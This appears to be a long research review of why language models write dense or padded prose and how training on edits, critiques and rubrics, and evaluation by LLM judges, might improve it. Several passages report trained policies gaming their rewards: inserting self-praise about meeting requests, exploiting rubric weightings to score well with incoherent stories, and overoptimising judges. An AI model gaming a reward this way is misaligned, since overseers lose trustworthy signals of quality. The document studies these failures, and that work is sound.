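They measured seven features that earlier research on language processing had linked to difficulty. The examples come from the models' own replies:

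| Feature | Example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, and no word announces the clause |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to revise the word's part of speech |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that usually needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The subject doesn't fit what the verb leads readers to expect |
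| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which noun modifies which |
| Long distance between related words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | The reader has to remember "guitar" until "teaches" |
| Word pairs that never occur in a reference collection | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Readers can't predict the next word |
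| High perplexity (words that are hard to predict from the two before them) | "not really a gear trap" | As above, over the whole text |

Many of these features save words. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and Clark and colleagues point out that a model can write that an asymmetry "bites" instead of explaining that it causes a problem. They argue that pressure to pack information into fewer tokens would favour such wording, but they don't explain why it would also move related words further apart.

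The study covered 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small versions of Llama and Olmo from different stages of training. Twelve models held conversations on ten everyday topics, such as learning the guitar at 40, with another language model playing the user. The nine larger models also fixed bugs in five software projects and discussed the fixes. All 14 wrote ten essays for each of seven school assignments.

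### Comparisons with people and with translations

As human baselines, the researchers used film and television subtitles for the conversations, StackExchange question-and-answer posts for the coding sessions, and 2,934 highly graded essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 18. All nine larger models used more rare word sequences than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that usually describe living things. In conversation, most of these models also put more distance between grammatically linked words, stacked more nouns together, and used more object relative clauses without "that".

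These comparisons are rough. An assistant's advice would contain more stacked nouns than film subtitles even if a person wrote it, because film characters rarely explain subjects such as mortgages. The results for lifeless subjects and rare sequences rest on the essays alone, because the researchers had no human figures for them in the other two settings. An adult journalist might also use more unusual word pairs than a 14-year-old.

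As a tighter control, they machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which roughly preserves the meaning but replaces the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model probably used it when a more ordinary wording was available.

Nearly all the text from the larger models had more unusual word pairs and higher perplexity than the translations in all three settings. Most of it also had more nouns used as verbs, more inanimate subjects and more object relative clauses without "that". Object relative clauses with "that" were less common than in the translations, which suggests that the models tend to leave out optional words.

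The effects were generally smaller in the essays, where the round trip left the distance between related words unchanged or slightly increased it. The number of stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models. Clark and colleagues speculate that compression builds up over a long exchange, whereas an essay answers a single prompt. If so, their strongest results apply more to conversation than to long-form prose.

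Machine translation also tends to replace unusual phrases with common ones, whether a person or a model wrote them. The paper doesn't report the same test on human writing, which would have shown how much of the change comes from the translator. But round-trip translation hardly changed the word statistics of text from the small models (the Llama models and the Olmo base model), so the translator is unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

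None of the seven features is a fault in itself. Shakespeare turned nouns into verbs, and a fresh image almost always contains an unusual pair of words. A machine translation can score as easier to read on all seven measures and still be dull. The measures concern only ease of reading, which the researchers inferred from earlier experiments instead of timing readers or testing their comprehension.

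### Differences between models

The three Olmo models are useful for comparison because they have the same size and origin. The effects were larger in the model trained to follow instructions than in the base model, and largest in Olmo Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Olmo Think has only 7 billion parameters, but its text changed as much in translation as the frontier models' text did, so these habits don't require a very large model.

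This fits the idea that training for reasoning makes prose denser, but it doesn't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards. The three versions also learned from different example answers, and part of the increase had already appeared in the instruction-following model. Olmo Think ran with a different system prompt from the others because its software discarded the researchers' prompt.

Claude Opus 5.5 had lower values than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven features in three settings). In eight of these, the 95% intervals didn't overlap. If the comparisons were independent coin tosses, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 9,000 tries. They aren't independent, since several measures come from the same texts, but the improvement is too consistent to dismiss as noise. Dense prose is therefore not an unavoidable result of progress, although the comparison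 doesn't show what Anthropic changed.

### Training under a length penalty

Outside researchers can't retrain a frontier model to find out what made it write this way. Clark and colleagues instead tested whether pressure to be brief could have such an effect on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each prompt described an event in a structured form, such as a man mailing something, with "the kids" as the recipient and "a book" as the thing mailed. The model had to describe the event in one sentence, and both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" were correct.

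A program checked each sentence and gave it the reward

R = c · f − λ · length

Here c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 if not, f is 1 if the format is right and 0 if not, and λ is the penalty per token. If the two sentences about the book have seven and eight tokens, a λ of 0.03 gives them rewards of 0.79 and 0.76.

Some runs also had a KL penalty with a weight β of 0.04. In those runs, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the shorter wording by e^(λΔ/β), where Δ is the number of tokens it saves. If the model first uses each wording half the time and the shorter one saves one token, it should end up using the shorter one 56% of the time at λ = 0.01, 68% at 0.03 and 92% at 0.1. Without the KL penalty, only the amount of training limits the shift.

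With the KL penalty, the preference for shorter wording rose gradually as λ increased. In every run with a length penalty but no KL penalty, the model ended up choosing the shorter wording almost every time. It did so over 98% of the time for the two trained constructions with an optional "that", such as "knew (that) the answer was wrong". People use both versions, and they are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. Without "that", a reader may briefly take "She knew the answer" as complete before reaching "was wrong".

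In runs with neither penalty, the model ended up using the shorter wording anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. So a reward that scored both wordings equally could still leave the model using only one of them. With the length penalty, the shorter wording became the dominant one in every run.

The habit spread to similar constructions that the training had not included, such as "was sure (that) the door was locked", but hardly beyond those. Only one of four unrelated constructions shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without the KL penalty. Another had little room to shift because the original model already preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies".

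This is good evidence that a length penalty can change grammar unintentionally, but much weaker evidence about what causes frontier models' habits, because the model was tiny by current standards and each answer was a single sentence. The experiment didn't test whether the penalty leads to stacked nouns, nouns used as verbs or lifeless subjects, and the limited spread to other constructions gives no strong reason to expect that it does.

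It is also unclear whether frontier developers apply such a penalty to the text that users read. A short explanation doesn't score higher than a long one on a unit test, so any pressure to be brief has to come from somewhere else, such as limits on how much text a model can handle at once. Developers do have a commercial reason to save tokens. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) advertises that Astra used 22% fewer output tokens than its predecessor on a set of professional tasks, but that figure doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model.

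### Padding and compression

Because reward models trained on human choices have tended to favour length, Clark and colleagues think that the pressure to compress more plausibly comes from verifiable rewards. The two kinds of training may then damage prose in opposite ways. Here is some invented advice about a boiler:

- **Padded:** "When it comes to heating your home, there are many factors to consider, and one of the most important is boiler pressure."
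- **Compressed:** "Recurrent sub-1-bar pressure flags a leak top-ups mask."
- **Plain:** "If the pressure keeps falling below 1 bar, the system is probably leaking. Topping it up only hides the leak for a while."

The two kinds of damage could occur together rather than cancel out. Preference training might teach a model to make ten points where two would be enough, while a token penalty teaches it to compress each point into a string of nouns. The text would then be both too long and too dense.

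The division between the two kinds of training also does not hold in every case. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models, after attempts to correct their length bias, gave long correct answers scores that were too low. A policy trained against one of these models could learn to compress its prose without any verifiable reward.

If density is the problem, human feedback is a plausible remedy. In Xu and colleagues' study of long answers, experts and crowd workers both based their choices most often on how easy an answer was to understand. Raters would therefore probably reject the compressed boiler advice, even in a hurry, but they are much less likely to notice a contradiction 9,000 words into a story. More human feedback could make prose easier to read without making it more coherent or interesting.

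### Competing priorities

Prose may also be poor because developers work harder on other things, even if training for code doesn't damage it. In that case, developers can add training for prose. But if the two goals conflict, some improvements in one will make the model worse at the other.

In the Interconnects essay, written when GPT-5 was current, Lambert attributes models' weak prose mainly to neglect. Preference training has to balance helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other aims, and developers tend to neglect style because it is hard to measure. He thinks no company would give up ability in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose, since almost all the money comes from things other than prose quality. His example is GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better than OpenAI's other models but was slow and uneconomic, so the company soon withdrew it.

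Lambert doesn't think more of the usual preference training would solve the problem. He also blames it for averaging away quirks and for training models not to express strong opinions, which he considers essential to good writing. He expects someone will eventually build a model only for writing. This would require completely redesigning the training that follows next-word prediction, at a cost he considers manageable. But he doubts the model would come close to the best human writers within a few years.

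Lambert also questions how much good prose matters to most customers. AI agents produce a growing amount of text that nobody will read, and people who ask a chatbot a question usually want the answer quickly. He thinks a literary style would be worse for most of his own uses. His argument is a reasonable defence of plain answers, but not of compressed ones, because those take longer to read.

The journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) summarises her essay for *The Atlantic* on models' poor writing in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*. She gives three reasons for the problem: writing is hard to evaluate, it isn't a business priority, and good writing needs real-life experience. She came to think evaluation might be the easiest of these problems to solve, because companies have put so little effort into it. One person who evaluated writing for the data company Scale AI told her the job involved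 counting exclamation marks to judge tone and grading fan fiction for "factuality".

Her main evidence is *Art or Artifice?*, which she takes to show that both experts and language models can agree closely about stories. But the models' verdicts in that study matched the experts' about as often as chance would predict. Her point about effort still holds, since experts can clearly judge a story by more than its number of exclamation marks. Her third reason is harder to address, because neither human ratings nor unit tests give a model experiences of its own to write about.

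The investment firm Y Combinator makes the stronger claim that training for code directly conflicts with good prose. Its *Requests for Startups*, a list of ideas it wants founders to pursue, includes "LLMs That Write Well" by Jared Friedman. He writes that models have become worse at writing as they improved at code and mathematics, and that the rewards that make them good at code "actively flatten voice and style". He argues that the large companies will always put coding first, which leaves an opening for a startup.

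Friedman offers no data, and as an investor he has an interest in describing a gap in the market. His diagnosis also differs from the one Clark and colleagues tested. They found that models use more unusual word sequences than people do, which we wouldn't normally call flat. Both complaints could still be right if a model keeps repeating the same odd phrases.

A startup would also have to find something to train on, and prose has no high-quality verifiable rewards. In another request on Y Combinator's list, Diana Hu writes that getting such rewards is the hard part of building specialised models for fields such as manufacturing and biology.

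Style changes measurably between releases. In *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, the podcaster Mignon Fogarty (2026) describes a count by the company Parse, which gave the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models. The share of answers containing "I'd" rose sharply from older models to newer ones. Fogarty finds this annoying, but the count can't show whether the writing became worse overall, or why.

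### What the developers say

OpenAI has admitted to neglecting prose in at least one model. In January 2026, a questioner at a developer event told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that users found GPT-5.2's writing unwieldy and hard to read compared with GPT-4.5's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had limited capacity and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. He added that even models made for coding should write well, and that he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

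Altman described a choice about where to spend effort, which supports neglect more than conflict as the explanation. That choice may not fully explain the decline. GPT-4.5's slowness suggests that it is a larger model, and Lambert finds that large models are more likely to produce a great sentence, so some of the decline could come from a switch to smaller, cheaper models.

By November 2026, OpenAI was advertising the quality of its models' prose. It describes GPT-6.2 Astra's writing as "more direct and specific, with fewer generic takeaways and less filler", and says that its cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, "writes clearly and naturally". The claims about Astra concern professional documents, such as investment memos, and the faults OpenAI lists are both kinds of padding. Removing padding doesn't guarantee clarity, since a model can also shorten its prose by compressing it until it is hard to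 follow.

Early users disagreed about the result. Every, a company whose staff test models before release, called Astra "a real step back for writing", according to reactions collected by Zvi Mowshowitz. One programmer found that Astra wrote much more clearly than the leading Claude models. Altman wrote at the launch that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases, though he didn't mention prose specifically.

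Anthropic's public evidence consists largely of other people's impressions. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes a customer who found the model's responses "clearer and more concise" than those of Opus 4.8. Opus 5 scored worse than its successor on nearly all of Clark and colleagues' measures. These results are compatible, because Clark and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.8 and a concise answer can still be dense. Anthropic's later statement that testers found Fable 5.2 clearer than earlier Fable models doesn't compare it with Opus 5.5 either.

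In his review of Fable 5.2, Mowshowitz recommends it for the hardest technical work but still uses Opus 5.5 for editing, where he considers Opus "actively better". Opus 5.5 also kept its lead on a few benchmarks in which a judge grades a finished piece of work, while Fable 5.2 made large gains on many others. Opus 5.5 is also very good at code, scoring 91.2% on the coding benchmark ProgramBench, compared with Fable 5.2's 85.6%. One user's preference is weak evidence about prose, but together with the drop in difficult features since Opus 5, it suggests that a model can be very good at code without writing as densely as its predecessors.

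## Training on edits, critiques and written criteria

Developers working to improve a model's prose still have to choose what kind of feedback to collect from people. A preference comparison yields one bit of information, however long the texts are. If a rater rejects a story because a deaf lighthouse keeper hears her brother shout in the last sentence, the comparison records only that the story lost. A reward model has to infer where the problem was from thousands of other choices.

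An editor could repair the same story by having Marta see her brother's lantern, and the edit would show where the flaw was and one way to fix it. A critic could explain the contradiction, and a teacher could write down in advance what a good story needs. Researchers have tried training models on such edits, critiques and criteria.

### What an edit records

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction, each 150 to 400 words long, that language models wrote and people with training in creative writing then edited. The editors made about eight changes to each paragraph, and every paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. In one, a narrator waits in a car during a storm. The editor's cuts included a clause about the rain "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart", and the score rose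 from 3.3 to 7.0.

The two texts in an ordinary comparison can differ in many ways, and both can be bad. An edited paragraph keeps the content and most of the wording of the original, so the two versions differ mainly in what the editor thought worth changing.

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a reward model on this material to pick the edited version of a paragraph and to predict the score of each version. They also trained an editing model on the same material to list the weak phrases in a text, write a replacement for each and insert the replacements.

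Only the editing model was trained directly on where the changes were. The reward model was trained on whole paragraphs and had to infer which differences mattered. It seems to have done this fairly well, because when the researchers applied the edits one at a time to new paragraphs, its median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, even though its training paragraphs contained either all of an editor's changes or none.

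### A benchmark of writing quality

To test the reward model, the researchers combined five collections into a benchmark of 4,729 judgements. Four of the collections present each pair in both orders, so there are 3,344 different pairs. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent:

| Pairs | Judgements | GPT-4o | o3 | AI-text detector | Trained on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published author or a model's version | 1,120 | 7.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
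| Stories from *Art or Artifice?* | 144 | 56.2 | 85.4 | 72.6 | 80.6 |
| Paragraphs before and after editing | 1,206 | 37.8 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 72.6 |
| Published author or a student's imitation | 300 | 47.7 | 67.5 | 47.3 | 67.3 |
| Chat users' votes | 1,959 | 55.4 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Average of the five | | 40.9 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 74.3 |

The reasoning models OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51.7% and 46.0%, so several of the strongest models of early 2025 did only slightly better than guessing, or did worse. GPT-4o nearly always preferred a model's paragraph to one by an author such as Alice Munro. All these models are now old, and o3 had already improved on the others.

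The average of 74.3% overstates how well the model trained on edits judges quality. When an author's paragraph is paired with a model's, the author's always counts as better, so a program that only detects machine writing would get a perfect score on those pairs. Without them, the model trained on edits averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%. The best evidence that it learned something about quality comes from the edited paragraphs, which three professional writers had ranked, but these resemble its training data. It did no better than chance at predicting chat users' votes, perhaps because the votes are noisy, or because chat users and trained writers want different things.

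### Choosing among rewritten drafts

The researchers then checked whether the reward model could help improve a text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. The editing models produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model was used to select the highest-scoring one. Nine experienced writers ranked the selected revision against the first draft and a random revision chosen from those that scored higher than the draft. Three writers ranked each set.

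The reward model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best. The random revision averaged 2.09 and the first draft 2.26, so most of the gain came from selecting among revisions rather than from revising. Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model's ordering 66% of the time. An individual writer agreed only 55% of the time when two scores differed by less than half a point, but agreement reached 80% when they differed by more than three points.

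One draft, about a father who predicted his child's literary success, calls his death "an inevitable yet profound shift". The selected revision says the death "brought with it an unwelcome heaviness", which is not much fresher. But it ends with the plain sentence "I swear I can still hear him now", where the draft compared the father's belief to a compass. The reward model scored the draft 3.30 and the revision 6.84, and the writers also preferred the revision. Even so, Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that their results are far below the quality of expert writing.

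People made the edits and judged the final results, so this method relies more on human judgement than any other in this section. But the test of the reward model was easy, because the model only had to choose among 20 revisions and nobody trained a policy against its scores.

Edits to single paragraphs also can't fix a slow middle section or an argument that changes subject. An expert could edit a whole 5,000-word essay, but that would take hours, and the edits still wouldn't cover any flaws the expert missed.

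Models may also be weak at choosing what to write about. The researchers retrained the reward model with paragraphs by prize-winning authors and creative-writing students, then used it to score models' responses to prompts of different lengths. With a 30-word description of the content, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With 150 to 200 words of detail, the newest models scored about 7.0, while students who wrote from the same detail scored 8.6. In the reward model's training data, the prize-winners' paragraphs were labelled 10 and the students' 7.5, so it had learned to rate human writing highly. That doesn't explain why the models' scores rose when the prompt supplied more of the content.

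### Reward models that argue first

In the main experiments with generative reward models, people contributed at most their choices. Another language model wrote the first set of reasons for the reward model to learn from, so those reasons were not an additional source of human feedback.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, built such a model for mostly Chinese text:

1. They began with about 30,000 pairs of written pieces and kept roughly 10,000, favouring those to which an ordinary reward model gave clearly different scores.
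2. For 1,000 of these pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote principles suited to the task, a critique of both pieces and a score out of 10 for each. It judged each pair in both orders, because it tended to favour whichever piece came first. The team kept the 500 pairs for which it picked the recorded winner both times.
3. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters learned to imitate the critiques.
4. Reinforcement learning then gave this model a reward of 1 for scoring the recorded winner higher and −1 for scoring it lower. A correct verdict with a margin under 2 points earned proportionally less.

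Training rewards only the verdict, so a critique can be wrong or irrelevant as long as it leads to the right choice. The filtering also removes many close pairs, although Gooding and Mansoor found that a reward model needs some of them to learn about coherence.

To train a policy, Jia and colleagues had it write 16 responses to each prompt and picked one at random as a reference. A response earned a reward of 1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 otherwise. They skipped prompts where nearly every response won or nearly every response lost. Since the reference comes from the policy's latest output, it improves as the policy does.

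They compared this policy with one trained against an ordinary reward model:

| | Ordinary | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Policy's average response length | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Length of unnecessary explanation and self-praise | 417 | 58 |
| Policy's score on WritingBench, a public benchmark | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Policy's score from the team's own evaluation model | 2.83 | 3.84 |

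The policy trained against the ordinary reward model began to produce gibberish, and about 22% of its average response explained how well it had met the request. It still scored higher on WritingBench than the other policy. The less accurate reward model was safer to train against, which is further evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to what happens in training. But the two runs also used different training algorithms, so comparing each response with a moving reference may have helped more than the written reasoning did.

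People compared only two other policies, which had started from a model already trained on example answers. On 166 prompts, they preferred the policy trained with the generative reward model 28 times and the one trained with the ordinary reward model 18 times, and called the other 120 comparisons ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. The improvement over the starting model was much clearer, with 47 wins, 13 losses and 106 ties.

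Li and colleagues' work on story writing, which used screenwriters' judgements for training, gives stronger support to written reasoning. Their reward model reads the character profiles, the plot so far, an outline and two possible continuations. It discusses qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, then picks a winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first analyses, for more than 4,000 pairs. The researchers kept the roughly 1,400 for which it chose the screenwriters' favourite whichever continuation it saw first. That is about a third of the pairs, and random choices would have passed the same test for a quarter. The analyses they kept therefore came from a model that often disagreed with the screenwriters but happened to agree with them on these pairs.

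People preferred the trained policy's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and preferred Gemini's in 25.4%. They also preferred them to stories from the policy described earlier that differed only in having an ordinary reward model, so the training algorithm can't explain that gain. The result is limited because the policy learned from story excerpts of at most 2,000 characters, and because the paper is inconsistent about who labelled the reward model's training pairs. According to the main text, screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 of them, but an appendix describes the data as machine annotations.

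Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried adding reasons, which Claude wrote after seeing five examples by professional writers. This raised a 70-billion-parameter reward model's average on their benchmark from 60.6% to about 69%. The much smaller model that scored 74.3% learned from the edits and scores without reasons, so reasons can help but aren't essential.

### Scoring a passage with a rubric

A rubric lets people state their standard once, after which an LLM judge can apply it to any number of texts. Suppose the task is to describe a moment in the life of a recent widow, and a model writes three versions:

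- **A:** Ruth laid two plates for supper, then put one back. Loneliness washed over her like a wave.
- **B:** Ruth laid two plates for supper, then put one back.
- **C:** Ruth laid two plates for supper, one blue with a chip from the Whitby holiday and one white with a worn gilt rim, straightened both on the lemon-print oilcloth, then put the white one back.

Here is a small invented rubric, with the scores a judge might give:

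| Criterion | Range | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the prompt | 0 to 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Makes the scene vivid | 0 to 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reveals character through action | 0 to 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Uses stock phrases | −10 to 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains what readers can infer | −10 to 0 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **9** | **22** | **27** |

The scores show why A loses to B, which a bare comparison wouldn't. But C wins, even though its crockery distracts from the gesture that matters. No criterion penalises clutter, so a policy trained on this rubric would learn to add more details like the gilt rims. The rubric's author could add a criterion for clutter, but the policy might then exploit another omission. Baldo and colleagues try to keep up by having a language model write penalties during training.

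Whoever writes the criteria also has to decide how much each one counts. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from EQ-Bench Longform, which has twelve criteria. The benchmark's standard formula gives avoiding forced metaphors five times the normal weight. One model trained for the paper wrote stories with almost no character, plot or coherence, but also with hardly any metaphors. It scored 41.9, while the model it started from scored 32.2. When all the criteria counted equally, the trained model scored 26.0 and the starting model 42.6.

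### Changing the criteria during training

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) introduced the basic way to train with a rubric. A judge reads the response and the whole rubric, then gives a single score between 0 and 1, which is used as the reward. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, used this method to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short fiction. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but in comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, the policy's win rate against the original model levelled off at 55% to 65% within a few hundred steps. The policy had overoptimised the rubric, as can also happen with a reward model. Its stories became less varied and more repetitive, and some contained stray non-English tokens.

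A further experiment showed how quickly it can happen. Motwani and colleagues trained separate models on single criteria, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. Scores on the chosen criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell. They therefore designed a method that changes the target at about that point:

1. The judge is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from.
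2. The policy writes eight stories for each prompt. The judge compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats.
3. Every 100 steps, a new criterion joins the list and takes half of the total weight, while the older ones share the other half. With 13 criteria, the newest counts for 50% and each older one for about 4%.

The policy can't raise all eight rewards at once, because a story can win only if another loses. The reward therefore never reaches a ceiling, unlike the single number, which did.

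It may seem odd that a model could improve by judging itself. The researchers express the expected gain from having a judge choose between two responses as

gain = μ × ν

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two responses to the same prompt. The other factor, ν, is the judge's accuracy in picking the better response minus 50%, with more weight given to pairs that differ more in quality. If two stories differ in quality by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 65% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.

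The formula connects two problems from earlier sections. If the policy's stories all become alike, μ approaches zero, and even an excellent judge has nothing to choose between. If the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors, ν can become negative, and training then makes the stories worse.

Motwani and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately. These are win rates against the original model on FictionBench, with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

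| Training reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single score, whole rubric | 57.5% |
| Single score, criteria dropped at random | 65.7% |
| Single score, criteria added gradually | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons, whole rubric | 69.6% |
| Pairwise comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories instead of scoring them. Dropping criteria at random also makes the target harder to exploit. This helped here, but it lowered the win rate on another benchmark from 61.1% to 55.4%. The order of the criteria doesn't seem to need careful design, since three random orders did as well as the original or better.

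Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If they had shared only a general preference for the trained model, they would have agreed on about 38%, so they must have been responding to the particular stories. This is good evidence that training improved the stories, and the training used no human judgement beyond the choice of criteria.

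The annotators compared the method only with its starting point, a model with 4 billion parameters. LLM judges made the comparison with fixed-rubric training. Because the judge used in training is frozen, it can't reward a distinction that the original model couldn't make. If that model rates ornate prose highly, adding criteria may not help.

### Longer stories

Most of these experiments used paragraphs or short stories. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on stories of up to 4,000 words and tested it on requests for up to 12,000 words. Their rubric awards up to 100 points for six strengths, such as narrative arc and voice, and deducts up to 151 for ten faults, such as over-explanation and inconsistency. The score can also move up or down by as much as 8 points for anything the criteria miss. Gemini 3 Flash scored the stories during training and had to cite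 evidence from the text for each score.

Models trained towards the rubric's strengths wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language. Shorter stories also scored too well because they gave the judge fewer sentences to fault. To correct this, the researchers multiplied the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the target length, with a minimum of 0.15. A story a quarter as long as the target keeps half its reward.

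They also brought human writing into the training itself. For each prompt, the policy wrote five stories, and a published story served as the sixth. Its weight in the update, after a short warm-up, was

0.4 × (human story's reward − average of the five) / standard deviation of the five

If the policy's stories average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the human story scores 0.50, the weight is 0.8. Training then makes the human story more likely. This partly overcomes a limit of ordinary RLHF, which can only reinforce texts that the policy itself generates.

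GPT-5.4 graded the results on the same rubric:

| | All lengths | 8,000 to 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Rubric training | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| Rubric training with human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Human stories themselves | 68.7 | 71.4 |

The rubric accounts for most of the improvement. The human stories seem to have helped more with longer stories, but the researchers trained each version only once, so the difference could be luck. A model trained only to imitate the same human stories scored −60.6, which suggests that good examples alone are not enough. When asked for the longest stories, the final model, POLARIS-9B, wrote only 72% of the words requested. Its coherence also declined as stories grew longer, though much more slowly than the original model's.

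Three models each wrote one piece for each of 20 prompts, and two annotators with copyediting experience rated the 60 pieces. With ties counted as half a win, POLARIS-9B won 67.5% of comparisons with the original model. It won 51.2% against Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size, with a 95% interval from 41.2% to 61.2%.

LLM judges rated POLARIS-9B more highly. Their Elo ratings on a creative-writing benchmark imply that Gemini 3 Flash would prefer it to the larger model about 70% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 61%. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge during training, so POLARIS-9B may have learned some of that judge's preferences as well as how to write better. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the human sample was small and less than half of it came from that benchmark.

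The annotators commented on qualities that the scores missed. They admired POLARIS-9B's voice and ambition, but repeatedly complained of jargon, heavy language and contradictory details. The automatic judge gave 83 out of 100 to a ghost story in which people measure rooms by latency instead of floor area. One annotator found the story deeply creative, and the other called it bizarre and not scary.

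The penalty for overwrought language had little visible effect. On EQ-Bench Longform, GPT-5.4 scored purple prose out of 20, with higher scores being worse. It gave the original model 15.5, POLARIS-9B 14.5 and itself 6.8.

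## Testing whether the writing has improved

Gemini 3 Flash supplied the scores used to train POLARIS-9B and later rated the model's writing more favourably than human annotators did. Using the same judge for training and evaluation tends to overstate the improvement, because training pushes the model towards whatever that judge overrates.

Changing the LLM judge helps only to the extent that the new one has different biases. Suppose a judge's score is a story's quality plus a bonus for a solemn ending. Training raises the average quality by 2 points and makes solemn endings so much more common that the average bonus rises by 5, so the average score rises by 7. With a different judge that has a weaker bias toward solemn endings, the bonus might rise by only 3 and the score by 5. Readers who don't care about solemn endings would notice a gain of 2.

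Tests of the judges can be circular too. In an earlier benchmark, Long-form RewardBench, LLM judges produced most of the "correct" answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* objects that this could build those judges' biases into the test, so that a judge with the same biases would score well.

### What a fair test needs

A convincing test would use human readers who supplied none of the training data and don't know which texts a model wrote. Researchers should specify which texts the model has to match, since beating last year's model is much easier than matching a published essayist. The choice of readers matters as much as the choice of texts, because trained and untrained readers in the imitation experiment had opposite preferences about ordinary models' passages. The pieces tested should be as long as those the claim is about.

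Such a test needs far fewer comparisons than training does. If readers really prefer the new model's essays 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Reading that many pairs of 5,000-word essays takes about 190 hours, a fiftieth of the time needed for 10,000 training comparisons.

Showing that a model has closed the gap takes more evidence, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one. With 400 comparisons, an even split has a 95% interval of about 45% to 55%, which would rule out all but a small deficit. Each comparison should use a different pair of texts, because having 400 readers compare the same two essays can only show which of those two they prefer.

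### LLM judges on long texts

Human reading is slow, so most published results rely on LLM judges. LongJudgeBench, the benchmark that *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* introduces, tests how often these judges agree with people about long texts. It combines six datasets, and the texts average about 9,250 tokens. The researchers tested seven models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Where possible, each model judged alone, with a rubric, with reference material such as an expert's report, and with both. Averaged over all these set-ups, accuracy was:

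| Task | Median length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 9,605 | 65% |
| Research reports with tables and figures | 9,610 | 45% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 35,949 | 56% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 35,949 | 54% |
| Creative writing | 2,179 | 58% |
| Checking a worked answer | 1,693 | 67% |
| Medical reviews, depth of insight | 4,516 | 50% |

The best set-up, Qwen3-Max with reference material, averaged 67%. These figures slightly understate how good the judges are. A judge gets no credit if it rates two texts as tied when people ranked one above the other, or if it gives no verdict because the text is too long for it or its safety rules make it refuse.

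The experts agreed with each other only 68% of the time on the plain-text research reports. LLM judges with a rubric matched the experts' average scores 71% of the time, up from 55% without one. An LLM judge with good criteria may therefore be about as reliable as another expert on this task, though the 68% and 71% figures may not measure quite the same thing.

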